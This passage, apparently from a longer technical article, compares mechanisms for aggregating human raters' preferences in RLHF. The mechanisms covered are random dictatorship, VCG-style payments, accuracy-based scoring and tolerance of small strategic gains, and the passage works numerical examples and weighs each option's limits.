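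Estimation error probably inflates the measured 41.8% loss, because errors in people's fitted parameters make them look more divided than they are. Those parameters predict only 60% of unseen choices on trolley problems, where guessing would get 50%. The assumption of linear rewards seems to matter less. When Wojtowicz and colleagues added squared features, a system that left out those features lost at most 4% of the best welfare.

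The comparison also leaves out a majority vote on each query, which is truthful too. If stakes are roughly equal, majority voting loses less welfare than random dictatorship because it never picks the option the minority prefers. A developer who faces only two-option queries should compute the loss under both rules before accepting one of 26% or 42%.

Other truthful rules show a similar gap between worst and typical cases. In *Smoothed and Average-case Approximation Ratios of Mechanisms*, Deng, Gao and Zhang (2017) studied random priority, under which n people take turns in random order to pick one of n items. Its worst-case loss factor grows in proportion to √n, but if each person's value for each item is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the expected factor is at most 1 + e (about 3.7). The bad cases require everyone to rank the items identically and to value each at nearly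 1 or nearly 0, and small random changes break this pattern.

However, an average over random rewards is weak evidence about a reward learner. With k raters and rewards drawn uniformly from [0, 1], even a learner that ignores every rater looks good on average, because its expected total is k/2 and no action can exceed k. Only measurements on real preferences are informative.

### Charging raters for the harm they impose

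Payments let a learner use the strength of raters' preferences without giving raters a reason to exaggerate. The standard scheme is called VCG, after the economists Vickrey, Clarke and Groves. It picks the action with the highest total reported reward and charges each rater for the reward the others lose because of that rater's report.

In the first manipulation example, action a is worth 0.50 to each of the two raters, while b is worth 0.75 to rater 1 and nothing to rater 2. Here we treat these rewards as amounts of money.

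| Rater 1's report | Action | Rater 1's reward | Charge | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | a | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Claims that a is worthless | b | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Without rater 1, the learner would pick a, which is worth 0.50 to rater 2. An honest report from rater 1 doesn't change that, so rater 1 pays nothing. With the lie, rater 2 loses 0.50, and rater 1 has to pay that amount. Rater 2 pays 0.25 for an honest report, because without rater 2 the learner would have picked b, which is worth 0.25 more to rater 1.

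The learner can also respond to real differences in stakes. If b were worth 1.20 to rater 1, it would have the higher total. Rater 1 would get b by reporting honestly and would pay 0.50, leaving a net value of 0.70, which is more than the 0.50 from a.

Honesty is optimal in general because a rater's net reward equals

$$\text{own reward} + \text{others' reward} - \text{others' best reward without this rater}.$$

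The rater can't affect the last term, so they want the learner to maximise the sum of their own true reward and the others' reported rewards. The learner does this if the rater reports honestly.

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapts the scheme to groups that share one fine-tuned language model, such as hospitals with different specialities. Each group reports a reward model and its number of members. The developer maximises total reward minus a penalty for departing from the initial model, and includes this penalty when calculating the harm each group causes the others. Each group then does best by reporting both its preferences and its size honestly, and no honest group ends up with negative utility.

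Sun and colleagues tested the charges by choosing among mixtures of fine-tuned language models. In one simulation, three groups with 3, 2 and 1 members cared about helpfulness, harmlessness and humour respectively. When it reported honestly, the helpfulness group got a value of 2.66, or 0.57 net of the charge. Overstating its size by half raised the value to 3.00 but lowered the net to 0.50. In another simulation, with groups of 4, 5 and 3, doubling its reported size raised the helpfulness group's value from 1.05 to 3.54, but a larger charge lowered the net from 0.43 to −1.83.

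The charges can be high. In the first simulation, the honest helpfulness group paid almost four fifths of its benefit. Sun and colleagues prove that, for the usual penalties, the developer can't lower the charges without giving up truthfulness or sometimes paying money out.

Calculating the charges exactly takes one extra training run per group, which is feasible for three hospitals but hardly for a thousand individual raters. Sun and colleagues suggest stopping these extra runs early, which preserves truthfulness but can make some charges negative. The scheme also needs an objective that adds up the groups' rewards, so it doesn't work for a learner that maximises the worst-off group's reward.

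The other limits concern the raters:

- **Money has to matter.** The proof assumes that raters weigh reward against money at a fixed rate. Someone who wants to change a model's politics at any price will pay the charge. Willingness to pay also depends on wealth, so the policy that maximises it may favour rich raters.
- **Raters need a budget.** If b is worth 1.20 to rater 1 but they can afford only 0.30, they can't pay the charge of 0.50. Annotators expect to receive money anyway. A developer can pay everyone a flat fee and deduct the charge without affecting incentives, but the fee has to cover the largest possible charge.
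- **Raters can collude.** Suppose two allies each gain 0.10 if the learner picks b instead of a, while a third rater loses 0.50. Honest reports lead to a. If each ally claims a gain of 0.60, the learner picks b. It would still pick b if either ally left, so neither pays anything.

Raters with identical preferences cannot gain by lying together to an exactly truthful learner that uses no payments. Payments can make such lies profitable, because one rater's report can lower what another is charged. A single person with two accounts can exploit this too.

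### Rewarding accuracy instead of taste

The bound assumes that raters care about the final policy. Some raters want only a fee or a reputation for being right, and a developer can make honesty the best way to get either.

In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) design such a scheme for applications like navigation. In each round, users report how likely one of two responses is to be correct, for example that Route A is congested. The platform fine-tunes its model on a weighted average of the reports. It later checks the reports against road sensor data and adjusts each user's weight according to their accuracy.

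To see how this can make honesty optimal, suppose a user believes that Route A is congested with probability 0.7 and reports r. If the user loses influence in proportion to the squared error, the expected loss is

$$0.7(1-r)^2 + 0.3r^2,$$

which is smallest at r = 0.7. The choice of penalty matters. If the loss were proportional to the plain error, the user would do best to report 1.

Hao and Duan prove that users report truthfully under their scheme and that its regret, a measure of cumulative shortfall, grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Regret under the median grows faster, in proportion to the number of rounds, because the median never gives full credit to the most accurate user.

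This is consistent with the bound because the users in the model want influence or payment for its own sake, and both depend on facts that they can't change. The assumption is plausible for contractors who answer factual questions and never use the product, but less so for someone who lives on a quiet street and wants the app to report congestion there. A rater who values influence only as a means could also report accurately for months, then use the accumulated weight on the one question they care about.

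Many RLHF comparisons have no correct answer to check against. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan propose a scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement to encourage effort and honesty in pairwise feedback, but they say they still hope to prove its guarantees. Paying raters only for agreeing with each other would work badly for matters of taste. A rater with an unusual preference for blunt medical answers would earn more by giving the usual answer, so the minority preference would be missing from the learner's data.

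### Tolerating small gains from lying

The proofs of the bound require that no rater can gain anything by lying, however little. In the four-rater table, rater 1 gains only 0.01 if the learner picks A instead of the compromise S, but an exactly truthful learner must prevent even that gain. The argument from unequal scales also requires preventing a gain of at most 0.001. A learner that allows gains of 0.01 can pick the best action in both cases. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't cover such a learner, so its loss need not be close to a factor of k.

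RLHF commonly penalises the policy for moving away from the initial model, which can keep the gains from lying small. Sun and colleagues prove that groups can usually still gain something by lying without payments, but the gain shrinks as the penalty grows. Suppose 10,000 raters report rewards between 0 and 1 for 1,000 responses, and the initial model picks each response equally often. The learner maximises total reported reward minus 200 times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy is from the initial model. The resulting policy picks each response with probability proportional to $e^{R/200}$, where R is the response's total reported reward.

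One rater can change R by at most 1, which changes any response's probability by at most about 1%. A liar therefore gains at most about 0.01, and no other rater loses more than that. The penalty reduces total reward by at most 200 × ln 1,000, about 1,380, or 0.14 per rater. An exactly truthful deterministic learner can lose almost 1 per rater. The same formula is standard in differential privacy, where it limits the effect of any one person's data. It gives little protection against a large group, since 500 coordinated liars could change a probability by a factor of up to about 150.

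Pooling labels also limits how much one rater can gain by exaggerating. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that with noisy labels, standard RLHF always gives raters a reason to exaggerate, even when the system chooses between only two options. An honest rater who values one option 1 unit more than the other marks it as better 73% of the time, but could exaggerate by marking it as better every time. With 1,000 equally weighted raters and the same queries in training and deployment, this raises the system's chance of picking that option by only 0.027 percentage points. For any preference strength, the rater's expected gain per query is at most about 0.28/k, where k is the number of raters.

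However, a lie that gains a rater little can still do great harm to others. The rater who destroyed nearly all the welfare of ten others gained only 0.1. A developer who gives up exact truthfulness should therefore also limit how far one report can move the policy.

### Which signs favour which option

Rewarding accuracy suits projects where someone can check the answers later and the raters don't mind which answer the model learns. It would suit traffic reports from paid contractors, for example, but not judgements about tone or politics.

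Payments make sense when a few identifiable organisations share a model and have their own budgets. The developer should be able to rule out side deals and duplicate accounts, and pay for an extra training run for each participant. A hospital network deciding who gets a kidney probably can't use payments, because letting participants pay for influence would be unacceptable.

If there are thousands of raters and each has little weight, the best choice is probably to tolerate small gains from lying. Most raters will never work out a lie that benefits them, and requiring exact truthfulness could reduce welfare far more than their lies would. This choice is riskier if anyone can volunteer, because an organised group can then supply hundreds of raters.

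Random dictatorship, or a majority vote on each query, fits a project that must promise every participant that honesty is their best strategy and can't use payments. A pilot survey can indicate how much welfare would be lost. In the four datasets, random dictatorship lost less welfare where majorities were larger. It is a poor fit if the pilot finds a second choice that nearly everyone likes, or a small group with far more at stake than the rest.
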